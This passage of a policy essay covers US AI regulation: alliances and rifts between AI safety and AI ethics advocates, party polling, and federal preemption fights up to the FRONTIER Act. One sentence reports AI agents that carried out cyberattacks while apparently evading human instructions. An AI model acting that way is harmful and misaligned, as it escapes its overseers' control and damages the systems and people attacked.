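Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote his June 2025 essay about people, including Ball, who take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously but oppose each bill meant to prevent it. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation and thinks the average AI bill is badly written, so he wasn't asking anyone to support every bill.

Salib began with the critics' complaints that the RAISE Act used vague words, that the state lacked the staff to enforce it, and that its penalties would be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. He answered that these complaints, even if true, apply to almost any law, since all laws have some vague terms and all regulators have limited budgets. They justify rejecting a bill, he argued, only if the critic can describe a better one and has a reason to expect it. Ball and the others hoped for a federal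 law, but the Trump administration was hostile to AI safety rules, and Salib saw no sign that Congress would pass any. In four years, language models had gone from being curiosities to writing code at an expert level. With AI moving that fast, he thought, rejecting a decent bill would probably mean having no law when one was needed.

Events since then support much of this. Congress hadn't passed a frontier law by autumn 2026. Salib also predicted that other states would copy a well-drafted law instead of writing incompatible ones, and the laws in New York and Illinois turned out much as he expected.

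Ball could point out that California still got SB 53 a year after SB 1047 was killed, and that from his point of view it was a better bill. A safety advocate would see a worse bill that arrived a year later without most of SB 1047's binding duties. Both can cite this history for their side because they disagree about what SB 1047 would have done, and that can't be checked because it never took effect.

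Salib's reasoning also applies to safety advocates who would hold back a frontier bill until ethics advocates had added their demands, or who would refuse one that legislators had weakened. Either choice makes sense only if the larger or stronger bill has a realistic chance of passing soon. The sponsors of SB 53 could have withdrawn their support in September 2025, when Wiener dropped the audits, but they continued to back the bill. Ten months later, Illinois passed an audit requirement that begins in 2028, two years before California's would have.

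## Distrust, party identity and the price of an endorsement

Unions and privacy campaigners supported SB 53, and one of these groups may well ask the bill's sponsors to back a hiring bill in return. The sponsors' answer will also affect how people see them, because people treat an endorsement as evidence of whose side an organisation is on.

In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), law professor Kevin Frazier called SB 1047 a "litmus test" for the AI safety community. People who supported it counted as members, and people who didn't could expect to be less welcome. Opinion didn't split along party lines, since Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna opposed the bill and Elon Musk supported it.

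A legislator who sees a safety group's name on a letter may also guess from it how the group will lobby on later bills. If most of the other signatories are unions and progressive non-profits, a Republican on the committee may stop reading the group's letters, and a Democrat may start to expect its support. Other advocates learn whether the group will help when asked. Companies that oppose the bill can tell undecided legislators that the group will back anything that makes AI harder to sell.

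An endorsement is most persuasive when nobody expected it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper by Luke Thorburn and others on the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics advocates, uses the term "surprising validators" for people whose support helps one side understand the other. Such people become rarer as opinions sort into two opposed groups. If a safety group endorses every AI bill that unions propose, people will soon expect its endorsements and find them less persuasive.

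Withdrawing an endorsement annoys the ally and doesn't undo these effects. If a group had withdrawn its support for AB 1018 when legislators cut the bill's audits, the group's name would still appear on the earlier committee lists, and a Republican staffer who had already decided that the group was progressive would have little reason to reconsider.

### Ball's warning about the left

Dean Ball worried about this kind of reputation when he argued against a popular front. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he wrote that AI safety could turn from a quirky and heterodox movement into "just another generic left-wing cause", and he saw the Hollywood actors' support for SB 1047 as an early sign of this shift. He admitted that the shift might work, since the public dislikes AI and politicians like to regulate. But he considered most safety advocates pro-science, optimistic about technology and sceptical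 of massive state intervention, and he thought the world would lose something if they gave up that outlook to join people who simply dislike AI.

His warning counts against signing a letter about a hiring bill only if AI safety still has Republican support, such letters would reduce that support, and the loss would outweigh whatever the group gains on the left.

Many Republicans support more regulation of AI. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October, found a similar gap between the parties on whether the government should do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

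The gap nearly disappears when pollsters ask about particular safeguards. In an AIPI poll reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, equal shares of both parties wanted compulsory safety tests before a model's release. AIPI campaigns for regulation, so its numbers need independent support, and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC provides a little. Most Democrats and most Republicans in that poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

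| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release should be compulsory | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| Nobody should build AI until it is controllable | 84% | 83% | Tech.co |
| AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | Tech.co |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
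| Opposes building more AI data centres (Georgia) | 79% | 47% | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

Americans seem to split by party more over the government's role than over AI's dangers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports the same pattern among local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, but Republicans were less willing to support regulation, including policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. By 2023, though, a majority of the Republicans supported regulation.

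The risk that an endorsement will alienate one party therefore depends partly on the bill's subject. Most members of both parties in the AP-NORC poll also wanted the government to protect workers, so a bill like SB 947 is fairly safe. A bill on the environmental damage from data centres is riskier, because Democrats care much more about that than Republicans do. A bill on discrimination is probably riskier too, given President Trump's order on disparate-impact cases.

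### A gap that is starting to open

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 31 per cent of Democrats. By June 2026, 49 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats were, according to the Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 percentage points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in either party.

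This may be a sign that the issue is becoming partisan, so Ball was right to worry about polarisation. But endorsements of ethics bills can hardly have caused it, because California's committee lists show none from the main safety groups. Trump's opposition to slowing AI is a more likely cause. Attitudes to the current government may matter too. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. A Democrat can want stricter rules and still doubt that this administration would enforce them.

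Some of the safety camp's own demands also divide the parties. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead. In a Fox News poll that May, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A safety group that campaigns for an international slowdown will run into this divide even if it has no dealings with unions.

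These voters haven't all made up their minds. In an April 2026 survey, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue either. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small lead on whom voters trusted to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant one.

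### Sponsors and party cues

Republicans in Congress have sponsored many of the bills that safety advocates want. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, Nathaniel Moran wrote the incident-reporting bill, and Chuck Grassley leads the work on whistleblowers. Josh Hawley has worked on AI with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal since 2023, when they published a joint framework for regulating it. By contrast, both lead sponsors of the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, an ethics bill, are Democrats. Some Republicans do sponsor ethics bills, such as Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, who sponsored HB 1709.

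Obernolte and Moran introduced their bills after unions and a progressive group helped pass SB 53 in California, so cooperation with the left in one state evidently didn't stop Republicans in Washington from taking up the subject. The bills are weaker evidence of how Republicans would treat a particular safety group that had cooperated with the left, because a congressional office may never have seen the list of SB 53's supporters.

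Climate change is the usual example of an issue that became partisan. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later compared news coverage with opinion surveys and found that Republican scepticism tended to grow after the coverage had featured Democratic politicians more heavily. Republicans were apparently reacting against the other party's leaders as well as following their own.

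That is a reason to worry if Democrats become the public face of AI safety. But Merkley and Stecula studied famous politicians in the national news, and few voters in Ohio will learn who signed a letter to a committee in Sacramento. Republican staffers and donors might. If one endorsement does partisan damage, it is probably to a group's private lobbying, while a televised campaign with leading Democrats could also affect public opinion.

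Climate policy also faced opposition funded by a powerful industry, as AI policy does now. The AI industry can use its political funds to try to make regulation look left-wing, whatever safety groups do. A group that gives up useful allies to avoid that label may find that its opponents apply it anyway.

### What a refusal signals

A safety group that turns down every request from the left also signals its politics. The techno-optimists whom Ball recommends as partners are sceptical of massive state intervention, a familiar position on the American right. If a safety group works with them on audits and then declines to help a union seek mandatory human review of dismissals, the union may reasonably conclude that the group sides with employers. The union would tell Democrats, who are now the more worried party.

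Ball could answer that a group can decline a request without siding with the employers, by explaining that it has no expertise in labour law. That explanation works if the group applies the same rule to everyone. It would look false if the group endorsed a Republican's bill on children's chatbots a month later, because the group has no expertise in child psychology either.

A group can limit the partisan signal by supporting bills from both parties and explaining each endorsement by what the bill would do. It could back SB 947 and Grassley's whistleblower bill in the same year, and write in its letter on SB 947 that a worker shouldn't lose her job to an unchecked error. A Republican staffer may still dislike the choice, but he can see that it wasn't made on party lines. Ball's warning is a good argument against joining a permanent coalition that obliges a group to sign whatever its partners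 propose, but a much weaker one against sending a single letter about a bill the group has read and likes.

### Why ethics advocates may not want the help

An ethics group may not want a safety group's name on its letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but many who worked on AI's existing harms were furious. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* uses two deliberate caricatures, "Ethics" and "Alignment", to describe the quarrel that followed, then shows that many people fit neither.

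Much of the resentment is about money and attention. Ethics advocates had struggled for years to get either, then watched the newer AI safety movement recruit students at elite colleges, place sympathisers in influential positions and shape how governments talked about AI. Some accused it of hijacking the conversation. Okezue Bell, a student activist, and Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained in The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI* that the foundation Open Philanthropy was spending millions of dollars on existential risk and even drawing funding away from organisations focused on ethics. Safety advocates dispute the imbalance. Bell and Rotenberg still wanted Congress to deal with both kinds of risk, and Rotenberg's organisation later supported SB 53.

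Ethics advocates also distrust the safety camp's closeness to AI companies. Some researchers lost their jobs after raising concerns about algorithmic harm, often at firms that now invest heavily in alignment research. Talk of extinction can help those firms attract investors and staff by making their products sound powerful, and it may give them influence over the rules. Frazier, who took many safety arguments seriously, was troubled by how much weight Wiener gave the companies' opinions of SB 1047. Wiener had celebrated a letter from OpenAI that, in Frazier's paraphrase, said the bill wasn't the worst thing in the world.

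The companies still fought SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety advocates work for them. But a campaigner can oppose a company's lobbyists while helping its marketing. Some ethics advocates mainly want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. A safety group would lose almost nothing by acknowledging this in a letter of support.

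It will have more trouble with people who think its central claim is wrong. According to the Thorburn paper, this disagreement is the main difference between the camps. Most people on the Alignment side think developers will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can control, while most on the Ethics side think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the line "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" from a 2023 *Nature* editorial. Other critics objected to loose comparisons with nuclear weapons and to claims made without acknowledging any uncertainty.

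The editorial appeared before AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had carried out cyberattacks while apparently evading human instructions. Those events make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. An ethics advocate could still treat them as ordinary corporate negligence and call for liability and security rules without believing that AI could cause extinction. A safety group can work with her on those rules.

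Safety advocates also complain that critics mock them instead of answering their arguments, call language models "spicy autocorrect", and accuse the whole movement of racism or eugenics. Some safety advocates have in turn compared work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Thorburn and his co-authors think the press and social media exaggerate the conflict. They withheld many of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't tell from the paper how common either kind of insult is.

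Another objection would apply even if the two camps liked each other. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023), policy director of Data & Society, asks people who care about present harms not to adopt "safety" as a shared label. He takes his example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made state violence look legitimate as long as officials followed procedure, and reformers ended up improving police bureaucracy. Chen fears that campaigners against data extraction and the loss of workers' power will likewise end up administering audits and reports.

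Chen's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to build an alliance on shared provisions, because the two camps' demands overlap most on audits and incident reports. He might accept that an audit catches some biased software but still object that it leaves the employer's power untouched. A safety group that wanted his support would have to back not only another testing regime but also limits on what employers may do, such as the ban on firing someone solely because of a program's output. It would also help to leave the word "safety" out of the bill's title.

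### How little the researchers work together

Campaigners get many of their ideas and expert witnesses from universities, where AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keywords and mapped co-authorships. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. If the field labels had been shuffled at random, the figure would have been 21.5 per cent.

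Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection is fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But most of that concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate generally, since the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields, so many researchers are evidently interested in both subjects even if they seldom write with people from the other side.

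In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to score 3,555 AI safety and ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, then checked a sample themselves. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged". Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned safety research, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned ethics research.

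Most papers that didn't mention the other field's concerns probably had no need to. Hiring, for example, is irrelevant to a paper on why an image classifier fails in fog. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's whole approach, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so as safety papers (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent). Another 59 papers connected the two fields' problems. Many of those were about whose values an AI system should follow, which involves both safety researchers' training methods and ethicists' arguments.

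One expert interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also pointed to money, complaining that an association founded to unite AI safety and AI ethics still reflected safety more, because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another believed that the two communities used different methods but shared a way of thinking.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can work without talking to each other, but lobbyists who want the same clause in a bill have to talk. TechEquity and SEIU supported SB 53 without waiting for those researchers to collaborate. The academic divide is more of a problem when a committee wants a witness who can explain both a bias audit and a test for dangerous capabilities, because few people have worked on both.

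### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

If warnings about extinction make people care less about discrimination, an ethics group has a good reason to keep its distance from people who issue them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing each sample for gender and ideology.

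Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

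The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

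One result in the second experiment did suggest a distraction effect. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they asked the question again in the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. A large distraction effect from reading such headlines therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. The experiments also didn't test the effect of reading about extinction regularly for years.

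Safety advocates have sometimes claimed more than this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

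The ethics advocates' complaint was mostly about institutions, which the experiments didn't study. A newspaper reader can start to worry about pathogens without worrying any less about biased software. But a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both a biosecurity project and a tenants' group, and a committee that spends its afternoon on frontier models has to hear the hiring bill another day. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people understand AI, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

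Safety money may also have increased total funding, since some donors who fear extinction would never have funded work on hiring. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of purely safety and purely ethics papers, 2,874 and 2,959, so ethics research has not vanished from the main conferences. But publication counts are weak evidence about campaign groups' budgets. Testing the complaint properly would require tracking grants to ethics organisations before and after the large safety funders arrived, and comparing the hours legislatures spent on each subject.

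A safety group can respond to the complaint before anyone does that research. It could ask one of its donors to pay for an ethics group's expert witness, or give an ally some of its time at a hearing on a frontier bill. Either would be a bigger commitment than signing a letter, and would probably be more useful to an ethics group whose letter already has fifty names.

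## Joining forces against federal preemption

Safety and ethics advocates have found it easier to sign joint letters when they wanted to stop something. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws or prevent states from passing them, which is known as preemption. Both camps stood to lose laws, because a broad enough federal ban would override California's SB 53 as well as Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

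### Why a measure is easier to block than to pass

Allies can block a bill if they agree only that it is worse than current law, but to pass one they have to agree on its definitions, thresholds and penalties, and on who may sue. A digital-rights group that opposes age checks and a parents' group that demands them can both reject a federal ban on state AI laws. If they win, they also have little to quarrel over, because each group keeps the state laws it supports.

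Legislative procedure also favours opponents of preemption. A preemption bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents need to stop it at only one of these points. But its supporters can attach it to another bill and try again, so opponents have to block it each time.

Such an alliance is also easy to split because its members share no programme. If Congress promised parents' groups that their chatbot laws would survive, the groups could stop opposing preemption without giving up anything they had asked for.

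### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, warned House members that the moratorium would bar states from enforcing rules on AI or automated decision systems. That wording covered both laws on frontier AI and laws on AI in hiring, and the moratorium included no federal rules in return for either safety or ethics advocates.

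The moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, negotiated a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where state law protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. The moratorium would last five years and spare state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cruz was offering children's advocates and artists a reason to leave the alliance, but a company could have argued that almost any rule was an undue burden. The AFL-CIO (2025) told senators on 30 June that the new version was "dangerously worse" than the original and asked them to strike the moratorium. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children and creators.

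On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption on principle, since even Cruz voted for removal after his compromise collapsed. In Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen credits the result to an alliance of Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and child-protection groups. Many of these allies would never have agreed on an AI bill of their own.

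### The defence bill and the executive order

That November, Trump urged House Republicans to try again. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, wanted to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The AFL-CIO (2025) objected on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose the idea. The bill's text, released on 7 December, did not mention state AI laws.

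Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which could not itself repeal state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, much as Cruz had offered to do.

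The administration opposed both camps' legislation. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier bill there was "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, and those with popular chatbots to publish plans for protecting children. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by more than two to one, so the White House's disapproval evidently didn't turn most of his party's voters against him.

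In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state AI laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws by statute, the administration was trying to do so through agencies and courts.

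### Who signed the same letters

Two letters to Congress show how broad the alliance was. Labour organisations led the earlier one, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), which the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, published. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the later one, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The table lists some of the signatories.

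| | Letter on workers, spring 2026 | Letter against preemption, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute | Alliance for Secure AI |
| Civil rights | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, National Action Network | UnidosUS, National Action Network, Disability Rights California |
| Labour | AFL-CIO, SEIU, Communications Workers of America | SEIU, Communications Workers of America, American Federation of Teachers |
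| Children | None | Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action |

Safety groups did more than defend their own interests when they signed the workers' letter. They praised bills on civil rights and workplace surveillance and asked Congress to make workers' rights a core focus of any federal AI law. None of the main safety groups had appeared among the supporters of such bills in California. Still, signing the letter committed them to less than endorsing AB 1018 would have, because they had no bill text to defend. The Future of Life Institute signed only after the organisers had delivered the letter.

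More than 130 groups signed the June letter. They included songwriters, environmentalists, the feminist group UltraViolet Action and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which grew out of religious campaigns against pornography. The signatories complained about sexual deepfakes, biased software for hiring and medicine, and AI help with biological weapons, but they demanded only that Congress reject the bill.

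The Alliance for Secure AI was the only prominent AI safety group among them. Two others, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, fought the same bill by joining Public Citizen, Demand Progress and other groups to collect thousands of petition signatures in Massachusetts, the home state of Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author.

### Federal safety rules in exchange for state laws

Trahan and Jay Obernolte had released the bill, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page draft on 4 June. Unlike the moratorium, it offered safety advocates something substantial. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A federal office that tests frontier models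 would get $300 million over three years.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that states could still regulate what happened at or after deployment, and that their general laws would remain in force. California would lose its law on training-data summaries and parts of another on labelling AI-made content, both of which mattered to ethics advocates. The new federal rules would replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the federal audit and disclosure requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

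The signatories of the June letter didn't believe that anyone could separate development from deployment. They reasoned that if a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to make a bioweapon, the company has to train the model differently and can then argue in court that the state is regulating development. They applied the same reasoning to a state rule against algorithms that refuse loans because of race. The argument is weaker for loans, since a bank can drop the software or change its cut-off without retraining anything. But the signatories also feared that the threat of long litigation would stop a state attorney general with a small budget from bringing a case, which could happen even if the companies' argument was poor.

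The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. Safety advocates mostly disliked it too. One safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, thought its frontier rules were the best in any federal proposal so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he judged the draft "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws.

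This refusal doesn't prove that safety groups would stand by their allies, because the draft threatened their own state laws as well. A harder test would be a federal law that imposed strong, permanent duties on frontier AI developers and overrode only state laws on discrimination, employment and children.

Safety advocates would gain a great deal from that. Frontier developers across the country would have to undergo audits and report incidents, and states would keep their frontier laws. Ethics advocates would lose the right to an explanation in Colorado, the bias audits in New York City and any chance of passing something like AB 1018 in another state. Children's advocates would lose state rules on companion chatbots. Neither group would get anything in exchange, except whatever protection from catastrophe the frontier duties provided to everyone.

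Several safety groups have already signed letters that would make this hard to accept. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute signed the workers' letter, which calls for a federal law that is "a floor, not a ceiling". The June letter is stricter. Its signatories, including the Alliance for Secure AI, would let Congress override state laws only if it offered "far stronger protections" in each area affected. Under that rule, a strong clause on bioweapons can't make up for a weaker one on hiring. The Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed neither letter, so they have more freedom to bargain.

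A safety group might still take the deal. If it believed that the frontier duties would noticeably reduce the chance of a catastrophe, it could think it wrong to give them up to save Colorado's notices, especially after Colorado's own legislature had weakened those notices. But the group could be wrong about the duties, and a later Congress could repeal them after the state laws were gone. Its former allies among unions, civil rights groups and parents would also fight the bill, which might then have little chance of passing. The group would have lost those allies even if the bill failed.

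### The FRONTIER Act reverses the bargain

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and rewrote the preemption clause. The new version overrides state frontier laws but leaves most civil-rights and children's laws alone, which is nearly the opposite bargain.

Section 9 of the text from Lori Trahan's office (2026) stops states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of how they handle that risk, or report incidents. States can still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, including through civil-rights, privacy and consumer law. They also keep their rules for protecting minors and for their own agencies' use of AI. The sponsors were targeting SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from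 her office.

The bill would give safety advocates more than those state laws do. It would require licensed outside assessors for the largest developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order could last 45 days if based on a preliminary finding, or a renewable 90 days if based on a full one.

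Many safety advocates who had rejected the draft welcomed this version. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode's Nathan Calvin called it a step in the right direction that left important issues unresolved. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

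Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same point more sharply in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, arguing that the licensed assessors would take years to establish themselves, while the state laws would lose their force immediately and permanently. The group also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and that its loose wording might preempt state laws protecting patients and consumers.

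The bill's text supports that last worry. The disclosure and audit clauses are tied to catastrophic risk, but the incident clause covers reports to a state of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier one. A developer might use it to challenge a state rule requiring reports of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The protection for civil-rights law also has a gap, because it applies only if the state imposes no duties on developers over how they build, test or release a model. A state law like AB 1018, which would have made developers test for bias, seems to fall outside the three areas that the bill overrides, but a company could still argue that the bill preempts it.

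At least one consumer group accepted the bargain. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology and consumer rights, opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption, the group called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office. Public Knowledge had not signed the June letter, so it broke no promise by changing its position. Many safety advocates also liked the bill, so the group did not abandon them either.

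The groups that did sign the letter could accept a bill like this on their own terms, but only if Congress fixed the timing. The FRONTIER Act's protections against catastrophe are stronger than California's in most respects, but they would have little practical effect for the first months or years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where EPIC's director, Alan Butler, set a similar condition. He thought a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard if Congress built it from the strongest state protections. Fiefia, on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risk to Congress and let the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, roughly as the bill does.

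A weaker bill would better test ethics advocates' loyalty. Suppose legislators removed the outside assessors and the emergency orders but kept the ban on state frontier laws. Ethics advocates would keep nearly all of their own laws, while safety advocates would lose theirs and get very little in return. The signatories' own rule would require them to object. It is much less certain that a tenants' group with a small staff would spend a week in Washington opposing the bill, and safety groups gave it little reason to when they stayed silent on AB 1018.

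### Where the fight stood in December 2026

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption from a ceiling to a floor, so that it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

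| Proposal | Federal duties for frontier developers | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans and audits, for three years | Laws on how companies develop models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, audits, outside assessment, emergency orders | Laws on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports, permanently |
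| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Similar, with added duties on AI that builds AI | Only less protective laws |

A federal floor removes most of the reason for the two camps to split, because neither has to give up its stronger state laws. But it also creates a new dispute over what counts as "more protective". A state might require faster incident reports than federal law does but set lower fines. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, they might strike down the faster deadline along with the rest of the state law, but if they compared them clause by clause, the deadline would survive.

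Technology companies have less reason to support a floor, since they would still face different rules in different states. The trade group CCIA wants a single national standard and was not among the organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. Democrats can stop another moratorium more easily than they can enact a floor. They will have only 56 senators, so a floor would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it.

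### What allies in a defence owe each other

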